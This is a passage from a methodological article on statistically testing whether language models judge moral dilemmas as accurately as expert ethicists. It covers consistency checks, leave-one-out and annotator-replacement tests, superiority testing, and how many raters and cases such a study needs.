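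Researchers can look for more of these cases. A dilemma that most experts misjudged from its first description, but whose answer became clear once someone noticed a missing fact, is more useful here than dozens of easy ones. But someone has to establish the answer on grounds other than the panel's vote, which nobody can do for most contested moral questions.

### Consistency across equivalent cases

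People can sometimes tell that two questions have the same correct answer without knowing what it is. If a model answers them differently, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use this to find errors in models whose individual decisions people can't grade.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports tests of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. In rare cases, rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%, although the position was equivalent. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. The chess result shows that a model can be inconsistent and still be much better than any human, so failing a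 consistency check doesn't rule out that a model is more accurate than experts.

Inconsistency also limits accuracy. If a judge answers the two versions of a question differently in a share $f$ of equivalent pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so its accuracy over both versions is at most $1 - f/2$. A model that changes its verdict on 20% of reworded dilemmas is right at most 90% of the time.

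The same reasoning applies to experts, and in their case it can support a claim that the model is more accurate. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. If both wordings pose the same choice and it has a correct answer, the philosophers' average accuracy over the two versions was 55.5% or 44.5%, depending on which option is correct. The upper limit of 55.5% holds even if all the philosophers made the same mistakes. A researcher could get a more representative limit on expert accuracy by collecting many such pairs from ordinary cases.

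Showing that a model is more accurate than the experts also requires a lower limit on the model's accuracy. Consistency cannot provide one, since a model can be consistently wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training made a model's moral answers more stable when the order of presentation changed. But when the two parties to a conflict each told their side, the model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as it had before training (44% of the time, compared with 45%).

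In the same study, showing the untrained model four selected examples also made it more consistent, but it then called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. The reordering test had missed this fault, which was detectable here because these scenarios had settled answers.

Current models often fail even the modest tests. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models compared violations of different moral principles. In 8 of 30 sets of comparisons, changing only the order of the questions changed whether the model's preferences passed a test of coherence. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asked models to apply a single moral framework to closely related cases and found inconsistency rates of up to 78%, though it used only a few scenarios.

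A researcher who designs such a test must decide which changes are morally irrelevant, and that is itself a moral judgment. The order of two options can safely be treated as irrelevant. But *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists closeness of relationship among the features that shift people's verdicts, and many people think they owe more to a sister than to a stranger. A test that treated the sister and the stranger as equivalent would penalize anyone who held this view.

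### Asking the experts again

Experts can also reconsider their answers after reading the arguments on both sides. This should remove careless errors, and if the model's argument includes a point the panel missed, the experts can take it into account.

To compare the accuracy of the model and the panel label, reviewers need to check only the cases where the two disagree, because they score the same wherever they agree. If they disagree on 20 of 100 two-option dilemmas and reviewers side with the model on 15 of those, chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable to the model about 2% of the time. For 14 of the 20, the probability is about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

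The reviewers should not know which argument came from the model, and someone should edit the arguments to a similar length and style. Otherwise the reviewers may reward fluent writing. Including settled cases with a persuasive argument for the wrong answer would measure how easily the reviewers are misled. The review should also include some cases where the model and the panel agree. Those cases can't change which of the two is more accurate, but they can reveal shared mistakes.

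The logic data that Chew and colleagues analyzed came from a procedure of this kind, in which raters later reviewed written explanations as well as labels. The odds that a rater departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. But the odds that a rater later rejected their own answer were about a third lower on ambiguous items. The raters mostly departed from the consensus on these items for reasons they still accepted two months later.

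The comparison is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the answers. People also have less at stake in logic than in ethics. Still, ethicists who read each other's arguments about the widow's question might well all stand by their original answers. That would show that the split was not due to carelessness, but it would not supply the correct answer needed to score the model.

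## How can a model be tested against one expert, the best expert or the whole panel?

Comparisons between models and experts often go wrong because the two are tested differently. Suppose five ethicists and a model are each right on 75% of two-option dilemmas, with independent errors. A fair comparison should rate the model as equal to any one of the ethicists.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
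| An ethicist with the majority of all five | 78% |
| The model with the majority of all five | 70% |
| One ethicist with another | 63% |

If researchers score everyone against the majority, the ethicist looks 8 points better than the model, because the ethicist's own vote helped decide the majority. If they instead compare the model's 70% agreement with the majority to the 63% agreement between individual ethicists, the model looks 7 points better, because majorities are easier to agree with than individuals.

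*Leave-one-out comparison* removes both advantages. Researchers set one ethicist aside and measure how often that ethicist and the model each agree with the other four, then repeat this for each of the others. In this example, the ethicists and the model all score 63%.

Researchers must also decide whether to score a model against the majority of the remaining experts or against each expert separately. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring against each rater and averaging the scores, unless there is an objectively correct answer and all errors are equally bad. Scoring against the majority gives a model the same credit whether the experts split 55–45 or 95–5, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose a large panel of ethicists splits 95–5 on four dilemmas and 55–45 on six. A model that sides with the majority only on the first four scores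 40% against the majority, but averages 65% against individual ethicists. A model that sides with the majority only on the other six scores 60% against the majority and averages 35% against individuals.

Resnick and colleagues find no theoretically justified method for cases where a correct answer exists, all errors count equally and nobody can look the answer up. They prove that no panel, however large, is guaranteed to give a model the same score as the correct answers would. They consider such cases uncommon, but anyone who claims that a model gets more hard dilemmas right than ethicists do faces one.

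### Holding out one expert at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace human raters. Applied to a panel of ethicists, it works as follows:

1. Hold out one ethicist. For each dilemma, find the share of the remaining ethicists who agree with the held-out ethicist, and the share who agree with the model.
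2. Count the dilemma as a win for whichever of the two has the larger share, or as a tie if the shares are equal.
3. Test whether the model does at least nearly as well as the ethicist, allowing for a margin $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat for every ethicist, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Count the ethicists the model has beaten. It passes if it has beaten at least half of them.

If the model answers "tell her" to the widow's question and the held-out ethicist would keep the promise, the model wins, because three of the other four ethicists agree with the model and one agrees with the held-out ethicist. If the held-out ethicist would also tell her, the result is a tie.

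The third step is a paired t-test. If $w_j$ is the share of dilemmas on which the model beats ethicist $j$, and $l_j$ is the share on which it loses, the test statistic is

$$t_j = \frac{(w_j - l_j) + \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dilemmas and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the results, with a win counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The t-test needs at least 30 dilemmas.

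Testing a model against each of five ethicists gives it five chances to win by luck, and the tests are related because they reuse the same answers. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5% even when tests are related. The model passes if three of the five p-values are 0.013 or less.

On nine of the ten data sets, at least one of the six models tested passed. The results depended heavily on what people were judging. In one data set, experts had rated replies to questions from queer teenagers on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity, but no model passed on any of four others.

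The test can be too easy to pass when most items have the same answer. In one set of ratings, the majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the items, so a program that always answered 5 would have passed. Likewise, a program that called every act permissible could pass on a set of mostly permissible acts. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items whose majority answer is rare.

They also describe a version for studies with only one trusted expert. The expert's answers become the standard, and the model and less qualified raters are scored on how well they match it. This could show that a model matches a particular ethicist's answers more closely than graduate students do, but not that it is better than the ethicist, who scores 100% by definition. To test a model against Kwame Anthony Appiah, for example, researchers would need other experts to supply the standard, or dilemmas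 with settled answers.

### Swapping the model into the panel

The Alternative Annotator Test needs raters who have each judged many of the same items. AltRA-Test, the procedure from Omar and colleagues, does not. It measures whether a small panel still agrees with itself after a model has taken one of the seats:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, and pick three human answers to each.
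2. Make a copy of these answers, and in the copy replace one of the three answers to each item with the model's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels ($\alpha_h$) and for the mixed panels ($\alpha_m$).
4. Calculate $\alpha_m - \alpha_h + 0.1(1-\alpha_h)$.
5. Repeat a few hundred times. The model passes if the result is positive in at least 95% of the rounds.

The last term in step 4 is an *adaptive margin*, which lets disagreement, measured as $1-\alpha$, rise by a tenth. If the humans' alpha is 0.80, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.78, and if it is 0.24, the mixed panel's can fall to about 0.16. The margin shrinks for panels of more than three because replacing one answer has less effect.

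A little algebra shows what the mixed panel's alpha measures. Three answers make three pairs, and two of those pairs include the model. If the model gives each answer about as often as people do, then

$$\alpha_m = \frac{\alpha_h + 2\alpha_{\text{model}}}{3}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{model}}$ is the model's chance-corrected agreement with one person. One of Omar and colleagues' data sets, called Scruples, contains moral judgments of real-life anecdotes. The human panels had an alpha of 0.38, which rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro took a seat. By the formula, the model's agreement with one person was about 0.49, so it predicted a random respondent's judgment better than another respondent did. But the respondents were members of an online community, not ethicists.

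Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated items with known correct answers. Models that were less noisy than the simulated people passed in 98% of runs with 200 items and 88% with 100. Noisier models passed in fewer than 5% of runs with 200 items. When the items had only two possible answers, as many moral dilemmas do, the less noisy models passed in 82% of runs, even with 200 items.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 real data sets, though not every model on every set. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Success depended more on the data set than on the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other sets, including one on hate speech.

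One data set, of photographs of objects and animals, had known answers, and the average person was right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of a model and a way of prompting it. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate models when people are nearly always right, but it is disputed whether people are usually right about hard moral dilemmas.

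The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the humans' alpha was below 0.05, in 6% to 12% when it was between 0.05 and 0.10, and in none when it was between 0.10 and 0.20. Omar and colleagues' minimum of 0.2 for human agreement excludes the cases where random answers passed. The ValuePrism physicians, with a kappa of 0.244, would barely meet it.

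AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test can also disagree. Omar and colleagues ran both on nine data sets, and the tests agreed in 68 of 94 cases. On a data set about irony, nine of 11 models passed AltRA-Test, but none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Researchers should therefore choose the test before they see the results.

A third procedure is the *Statistical Turing Test*, which He, Leng and colleagues (2025) use in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* They replace all of one rater's answers with the model's and recalculate alpha, repeat this for each rater in turn, and compare the average result with the original alpha. The test is stricter than the other two in one respect, because the model fails if the average is too far above the original alpha as well as if it is too far below. The margin allowed is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of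 people.

GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. Alpha also barely changed for judging the truth of political statements (0.100 with the model and 0.098 without), but the model failed there because the estimates were too variable to rule out a larger difference. That panel had 43 members, so replacing one could change alpha only slightly. Even replacing one person's answers with random ones lowered it only to 0.090.

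### Why passing supports replacement but not superiority

The Alternative Annotator Test and AltRA-Test are *non-inferiority tests*, which check whether the model is at most a certain margin worse than a human rater, with the margin fixed in advance. The Statistical Turing Test is an *equivalence test*, which a model can fail by being too good. To support a claim that a model beats experts, researchers need a *superiority test*, which has no margin and requires evidence that the model's advantage is greater than zero.

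The table shows how the same data can support one claim but not another. The model's advantage is the percentage of dilemmas it wins against an ethicist minus the percentage it loses, and the margin is 10 points.

| 90% confidence interval for the model's advantage | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? | Superior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 to +20 | No | No | No |
| −4 to +6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| +1 to +9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
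| +6 to +14 | Yes | No | Yes |

A margin makes sense for someone deciding whether to pay for more human labels, since models are much cheaper than people and a small loss of quality may be worth it. Calderon and colleagues set the largest margin for experts because experts cost the most. But this means that a model can pass against ethicists by winning 10% of the dilemmas and losing 25%, if there are enough dilemmas to estimate the difference precisely, even though the same record would fail against crowdworkers.

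AltRA-Test's margin can also allow a model to pass when it is much less accurate than the experts. Suppose experts are right about 75% of the time with independent errors, and their alpha is 0.244. The margin allows the mixed panel's alpha to fall to 0.168, which, by the formula above, happens when the model's agreement with one expert is 0.13. If the model's errors were also independent, it would reach that agreement by being right on 63% of the dilemmas. So with enough dilemmas, a model that was right 65% of the time would pass the test as a replacement for experts who were right 75% of the time.

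The margins also affect the results. In 12 of the 71 combinations that passed AltRA-Test, the model lowered the panel's agreement. Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models. On nine of the ten data sets, none of the four passed with a margin below 0.05. They recommend a margin of zero for researchers who want to show that models outperform people.

### A correct dissenter loses

Even with no margin, these tests reward agreement with the other raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their scoring rule, the best possible model gives the majority's answer to every item. No expert scores higher than this model on any item.

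A model that is always right can do much worse. In the earlier example, a large panel is unanimously wrong on 20% of dilemmas, and each member is right 75% of the time on the rest. The always-right model loses to every ethicist on the dilemmas the panel gets unanimously wrong. On the rest, it beats a given ethicist whenever that ethicist is wrong, which happens on another 20% of all dilemmas. Its wins and losses cancel out, so the test shows no advantage over people who are wrong 40% of the time. A model that copies the majority also wins on 20% of dilemmas but loses on none.

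Omar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations. When the simulated people were split into a large group and a small group with different views, a model that followed the small group rarely passed, even if it was less noisy than the people. In another simulation, raters tended to choose the same wrong answer. Models that were less noisy than the raters passed in every run if the models shared this tendency, but in only 91% of runs if they didn't.

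A model beats an expert in a leave-one-out test if it predicts the other experts' answers better than that expert does. To show that the model is right more often, researchers need a standard independent of the panel's votes, such as settled cases or a blind review of the disagreements.

With such a standard, the rest of the Alternative Annotator Test still works, and counting wins against individuals is useful. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

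### Beating the best member

Researchers usually don't know in advance which expert is best. If they pick the top scorer on a set of dilemmas and compare the model with that person on the same set, they give the expert credit for luck. Suppose ten ethicists are each right 70% of the time. On 50 dilemmas with settled answers, the top scorer will typically get about 80%. A model that is right 75% of the time would appear less accurate than the top scorer, although it is more accurate than all ten ethicists.

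Researchers can solve this by choosing the expert on one set of dilemmas and comparing the model with that expert on another. Good luck on the first set does not carry over, so the chosen ethicist would average 70% on the second. Researchers can also swap the two sets and average the results, so that every dilemma contributes to the comparison. Both sets need settled answers, because in the running example, choosing the expert by agreement with colleagues would pick one of the two least accurate ethicists.

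Splitting the dilemmas can make the opponent too weak, though. If one ethicist is right 80% of the time and another 70%, picking the one who scores higher on 50 dilemmas will select the wrong one about 12% of the time. Mistakes are more likely with more candidates. The study therefore shows only that the model beat the ethicist who scored highest on the selection dilemmas, who may not be the best on the panel.

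To claim that a model beats every member of the panel, researchers can run a superiority test against each expert and require the model to pass every test. They don't need to correct for multiple tests, because a lucky result against one expert isn't enough to support the claim. But the model must show a clear advantage over even the strongest expert, which may take many dilemmas.

### Beating the whole panel

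A panel's combined answer would score 100% against itself, so a fair test needs a second panel. Resnick and colleagues call the panel that competes with the model the *benchmark panel* and the one that supplies the standard the *evaluation panel*. The two can come from different groups, such as physicians for the benchmark panel and ethicists for the evaluation panel. Researchers with only one group of 12 ethicists can split it at random into two panels of six and average the results over many splits.

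They can also vary the size of the benchmark panel to see how large it must be to match the model. The table shows this for ethicists who are each right 75% of the time and whose errors are independent. The last column shows how often each competitor agrees with one ethicist from the evaluation panel.

| Competitor | Correct | Agreement with a separate ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| One ethicist | 75% | 62.5% |
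| Majority of three | 84% | 67.2% |
| Majority of five | 90% | 69.8% |
| Majority of seven | 93% | 71.5% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 75.0% |

A model that agreed with the separate ethicists 68.5% of the time would be better than a panel of three but worse than a panel of five. Resnick and colleagues call the panel size at which humans overtake the model its *rater equivalence*, and they estimate it by interpolating between panel sizes. The model in their illustration has a rater equivalence of 1.96, so it is slightly worse than two raters together.

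This number is meaningful only if the benchmark panel combines its answers well. If the panel's answer were that of a randomly chosen member, a panel of any size would score 62.5%, and a model slightly better than one ethicist would appear to beat a panel of a thousand. Resnick and colleagues give a method for combining answers into probabilities and prove that it is the best possible under one common scoring rule.

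For ratings on a scale, classical test theory gives a formula for the *panel-equivalent number*, the number of experts whose average rating is as good as the model's. Let $r$ be the model's correlation with the evaluation panel's average, and let $\rho_E$ be the reliability of that average. Correcting for the evaluation panel's noise gives

$$q^2 = \frac{r^2}{\rho_E}$$

where $q$ is the model's estimated correlation with the true scores, meaning the average opinion of all experts. For the average of $n$ experts, the squared correlation with the true scores is the reliability given by the Spearman–Brown formula. The model equals $n$ experts when the two are the same:

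$$\frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1} = q^2$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with $n$ gives $n\rho_1(1-q^2) = q^2(1-\rho_1)$, so

$$n = \frac{q^2\,(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1\,(1-q^2)}$$

In the earlier example, one ethicist's ratings had a reliability of 0.30, the average of six had a reliability of 0.72, and a model correlated with that average at 0.60, so $q^2$ is 0.36/0.72 = 0.50, and $n$ is (0.50 × 0.70)/(0.30 × 0.50), or about 2.3. To equal a panel of six, the model would need to correlate with the average at 0.72.

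The estimate is imprecise. If the study used 100 acts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.60 would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. Even if the reliabilities are known exactly, the corresponding panel-equivalent numbers run from 1.0 to 5.6, so the model could be as good as one ethicist or as good as a panel of five.

To claim that the model beats a panel of six ethicists, researchers should correlate the model's judgments with an evaluation panel's, then correlate the six ethicists' judgments with the same evaluation panel's. They should subtract the second correlation from the first and calculate a confidence interval for the difference by resampling both the acts and the ethicists. The claim is supported if the whole interval is above zero.

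Even then, the standard is average expert opinion. In the earlier variation of this example, a third of the variance in the true scores came from the ethicists' shared mistakes. A model that judged the wrongness of every act correctly would then have a $q^2$ of 2/3 and a panel-equivalent number of 4.7, so it would appear to lose to the panel of six.

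## How many experts and how many cases are needed?

A study can use expert raters for three purposes, each of which requires a different number of people: to make the panel's label reliable, to help distinguish the model from its opponent, and to represent the experts who did not take part. For example, six ethicists might be enough to produce a fairly reliable average rating but far too few to represent the profession.

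### Raters for a reliable panel label

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, $\rho_k$, from the reliability of one, $\rho_1$. Solving it for $k$ gives the number of raters that a target reliability requires:

$$k = \frac{\rho_k}{1-\rho_k}\cdot\frac{1-\rho_1}{\rho_1}$$

If one ethicist's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, a panel needs 10 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 (4 × 2.33 = 9.3, rounded up) and 21 to reach 0.90.

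| Reliability of one rater | Target 0.70 | Target 0.80 | Target 0.90 | Target 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21 | 36 | 81 | 171 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| *Perfect model's correlation with the average* | *0.84* | *0.89* | *0.95* | *0.97* |

Raising the target reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 roughly doubles the number of raters needed but raises the ceiling only from 0.89 to 0.95. The number of raters also depends heavily on $\rho_1$, which researchers have to estimate from a pilot study. If the pilot can't distinguish a $\rho_1$ of 0.20 from one of 0.40, the number needed to reach 0.80 could be anywhere from 6 to 16.

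The panel can be smaller if the same people rate every case. Suppose 2 of the 7 units of error variance in the ethicists' ratings come from differences in strictness. If everyone rates every act, a strict ethicist lowers all the averages equally and doesn't change how the acts compare. The remaining error variance is 5, $\rho_1$ is effectively 3/8, and 7 ethicists are enough instead of 10. If different ethicists rate different acts, differences in strictness count as noise. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the variance between raters separately and dividing both it and the leftover noise by the number of raters.

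According to the same paper, 200 dialogues with five raters each give an 80% chance of detecting a single-rater reliability as low as about 0.06. But the average of five such raters would have a reliability of only 0.24. Agreement clearly better than chance therefore doesn't show that the panel is large enough.

Majority votes can require much larger panels. If 80% of all ethicists favor one answer, the majority of a random panel of 7 will choose that answer at least 95% of the time. To be that reliable, the panel needs about 65 members if 60% favor the answer, and about 270 if 55% do. No realistic panel can reliably label a closely balanced dilemma by majority vote, so researchers should report the vote shares for such cases.

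### Cases for telling the model from its opponent

A comparison between a model and an ethicist averages over many cases, so the label on each case can be noisy. Suppose the model is right on 80% of two-option dilemmas and the ethicist on 70%, with independent errors. The model alone is right on 24% and the ethicist alone on 14%. If the correct answers are known, the number of dilemmas that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly

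$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{q-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $q$ is the share of dilemmas on which exactly one of the two is right (0.38) and $\delta$ is the model's advantage (0.10). That comes to about 290 dilemmas. An advantage of 20 points would need about 60, and an advantage of 5 points about 1,250. With the 30 dilemmas that Calderon and colleagues set as the minimum for their t-test, the advantage would have to be about 25 points.

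If the correct answers come from a separate panel, mistakes in the panel's labels shrink the measured advantage. When a label is right with probability $a$, independently of the model and the ethicist, the measured advantage falls from $\delta$ to $(2a-1)\delta$. The table shows this effect when each panel member is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. The last column assumes that writing and screening a new dilemma costs as much as five ratings.

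| Raters per dilemma | Label is right | Visible advantage (points) | Dilemmas needed | Total ratings | Total cost (in ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 5.0 | 1,186 | 1,186 | 7,116 |
| 3 | 84% | 6.9 | 624 | 1,872 | 4,992 |
| 5 | 90% | 7.9 | 467 | 2,335 | 4,670 |
| 7 | 93% | 8.6 | 397 | 2,779 | 4,764 |

One rater per dilemma requires the fewest ratings. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers on a fixed budget of noisy labels is to buy a single label for as many items as possible. But the theorem counts only the cost of labels. Good moral dilemmas are also expensive (the ValuePrism physicians rejected more than half of the candidates), and when that cost is included, five raters per dilemma is cheapest in this example. Larger panels also help with Xu and colleagues' method of certifying a model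 without known answers, which could not succeed with three experts in the earlier example.

### Why some studies recommend one rater and others a hundred

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used real ratings to test whether results are more stable with more documents or with more ratings per translation. Professional translators had marked the errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators checking each one. Riley and colleagues simulated repeated studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then measured how often all the significant differences between translation systems in one study had the same direction in another. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

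They compared only one rating with two, and they warn that the result may not hold for less experienced raters. Their simulated studies reused the same six or seven translators for each language, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with new ones.

Later simulations often support using many more raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated one model that answers exactly as people do and another whose answers are slightly distorted, then checked how much data a test needs to tell them apart. When they scored each model by how far its average rating was from the human average, the test needed at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, adding items helped more than adding raters.

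The choice of score explains much of the difference between these studies. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for answers in categories, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. It used three datasets: DICES (350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety), a set of social-media comments rated for toxicity, and D3code (items rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries). One or two ratings per item worked best for matching the majority answer on all three datasets. For matching the full distribution of answers, the best number of ratings per item was 80 on DICES, 120 on the toxicity set and 140 on D3code.

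A soft label needs many raters because with only one rating, every item looks unanimous. But when the total number of ratings is fixed, adding raters per item makes accuracy a worse test, partly because it leaves fewer items. In these simulations, each model also gives as many answers per item as the human panel does, and taking the majority of a model's answers hides its occasional errors. With 2,500 toxicity ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs when the panel and each model gave one answer per item, and in 41% when they gave 100.

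Real language models answered the ValuePrism cases consistently, rather than varying as a crowd of people would. The simulated numbers are therefore a poor guide for a model that gives one fixed verdict per dilemma, but the advice to use many raters for soft labels should still hold.

The simulations of 2024 and 2025 also treated every rating as if it came from a new person. But a rater who finds everything offensive affects every item they rate, and adding items doesn't average out that habit. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the difference this makes by resampling real ratings in two ways. One method drew raters separately for each item, which ignores their habits. The other kept each rater's answers together, across all items in DICES and within batches of 20 comments in the toxicity data.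 The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget.

| Data and target | Raters' habits ignored | Raters' habits tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, majority answer | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| DICES, distribution of answers | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity, majority answer | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |
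| Toxicity, distribution of answers | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

Tracking raters' habits raised the required budget for toxicity and increased the best number of raters for both distribution targets. In the first row, the budget stayed the same, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The figure of 100 for DICES was the largest number tested, so the true optimum could be higher.

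These numbers are rough. For the majority answer on DICES, the 2025 simulation favored one rating per item and the 2026 one favored 40, so the results depend on the simulation method as well as the data. The number of ratings needed also depends on how much the models differ. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty write that researchers often need more than 10 raters per item but that about 1,000 ratings total can be enough. The simulations behind that advice replaced 30% of the worse model's answer pattern with noise. When the 2026 study replaced only 20%, even 50,000 ratings were too few to detect the difference in accuracy on DICES in simulations that tracked raters' habits.

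### Experts who represent the profession

The research on budgets mostly asks how to compare two models. A claim that a model beats *ethicists* also depends on how many ethicists it faced. Suppose the model beats a share $\pi$ of all ethicists. If researchers pick $m$ of them at random, the probability that the model beats every one is $\pi^m$. The 95% lower bound on $\pi$ is the value at which a clean sweep would happen only 5% of the time:

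$$\pi_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/m}$$

| Ethicists, all clearly beaten | The model beats at least this share of ethicists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A model that beats three ethicists out of three might still fail to beat 63% of the profession. Five wins out of five are just enough to claim that it beats most ethicists. If it wins nine comparisons out of ten instead of all ten, the lower bound on the share of ethicists it beats falls from 74% to 61%. Claiming that it beats at least 90% of ethicists takes 29 wins out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if it fails once.

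More dilemmas make each win more certain, but they don't raise these bounds. The bounds also assume that the experts were sampled at random. Volunteers from a few university departments may be unusually able, unusually similar or unusually interested in AI, and no formula corrects for that.

### Experts, cases and graders as samples

Researchers more often report the model's average advantage than the share of experts it beats. Let $D_{ij}$ be the model's advantage over ethicist $j$ on dilemma $i$: 1 if only the model is right, −1 if only the ethicist is, and 0 otherwise. A *crossed random-effects model* splits it into parts:

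$$D_{ij} = \mu + e_j + c_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average advantage over all ethicists and all dilemmas of this kind. The term $e_j$ is higher for weaker ethicists, $c_i$ is higher for dilemmas that favor the model, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. "Crossed" means that every ethicist judges every dilemma. "Random" means that the study treats its ethicists and dilemmas as samples from larger groups. With $m$ ethicists and $n$ dilemmas, the variance of the estimated advantage is

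$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{mn}$$

Only more ethicists can reduce the first term, and only more dilemmas can reduce the second. Suppose again that the model is right 80% of the time and the average ethicist 70%, and that ethicists' accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. If errors are otherwise independent, $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.0064, $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.16 and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.20. The variance between dilemmas is large because each mistake the model makes counts against it in the comparison with every ethicist. The table gives the standard error of the model's 10-point advantage, in percentage points.

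| Ethicists | 100 dilemmas | 1,000 dilemmas | Unlimited dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

With five ethicists and 1,000 dilemmas, the advantage is 2.6 standard errors, which is not significant because a t-test with only five ethicists requires about 2.8. Spreading the same 5,000 judgments over 14 ethicists and 357 dilemmas would reduce the standard error to 3.1 points, and the result would be significant.

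A study with one ethicist is weaker than the first row suggests, because its data contain no information about how much ethicists differ. Such a study cannot be used to estimate $\sigma_e^2$ or to check the 8 points assumed in the table. More raters or dilemmas would not have allowed the comparison between GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah to support a claim about ethicists in general, because Appiah was the only ethicist in it.

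When people grade the answers, the graders are a third sample. If $h$ graders differ in how much they favor the model's answers, with variance $\sigma_g^2$, the formula gains a term $\sigma_g^2/h$, plus smaller terms for their reactions to particular ethicists and dilemmas.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how much this term can matter. Eight language models summarized 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The differences between the models were far larger than the noise in individual ratings would explain (p < 10⁻¹⁶), and 19 of the 28 pairs differed significantly. This is the right test if the claim is only about those three raters. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three as a sample of possible raters, the differences between models were smaller than the raters' disagreements about them would produce by chance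 (p = 0.76), and no pair differed significantly.

Leaving out one rater could move Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first or last, partly because one rater strongly preferred longer strings of emojis and another did not. Graders of moral advice could also differ in whether they prefer longer answers.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that with three raters, no number of sentences could raise the reliability of the models' average scores to 0.80. With 290 sentences, they would need 27 raters to reach 0.80 and 70 to reach 0.90. Even these numbers are probably too low, because Sadab and Sakhawat appear to treat the observed differences between the models' averages as real, although the raters' disagreements alone could have produced them. However, rating emojis is a far more arbitrary task than grading moral arguments, so a panel of ethicists might need fewer graders.

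How researchers assign graders also matters. Riley and colleagues found that having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings, compared with assigning translations at random. So in a study of moral advice, the same grader should grade both the model's and the ethicist's answers to a dilemma.

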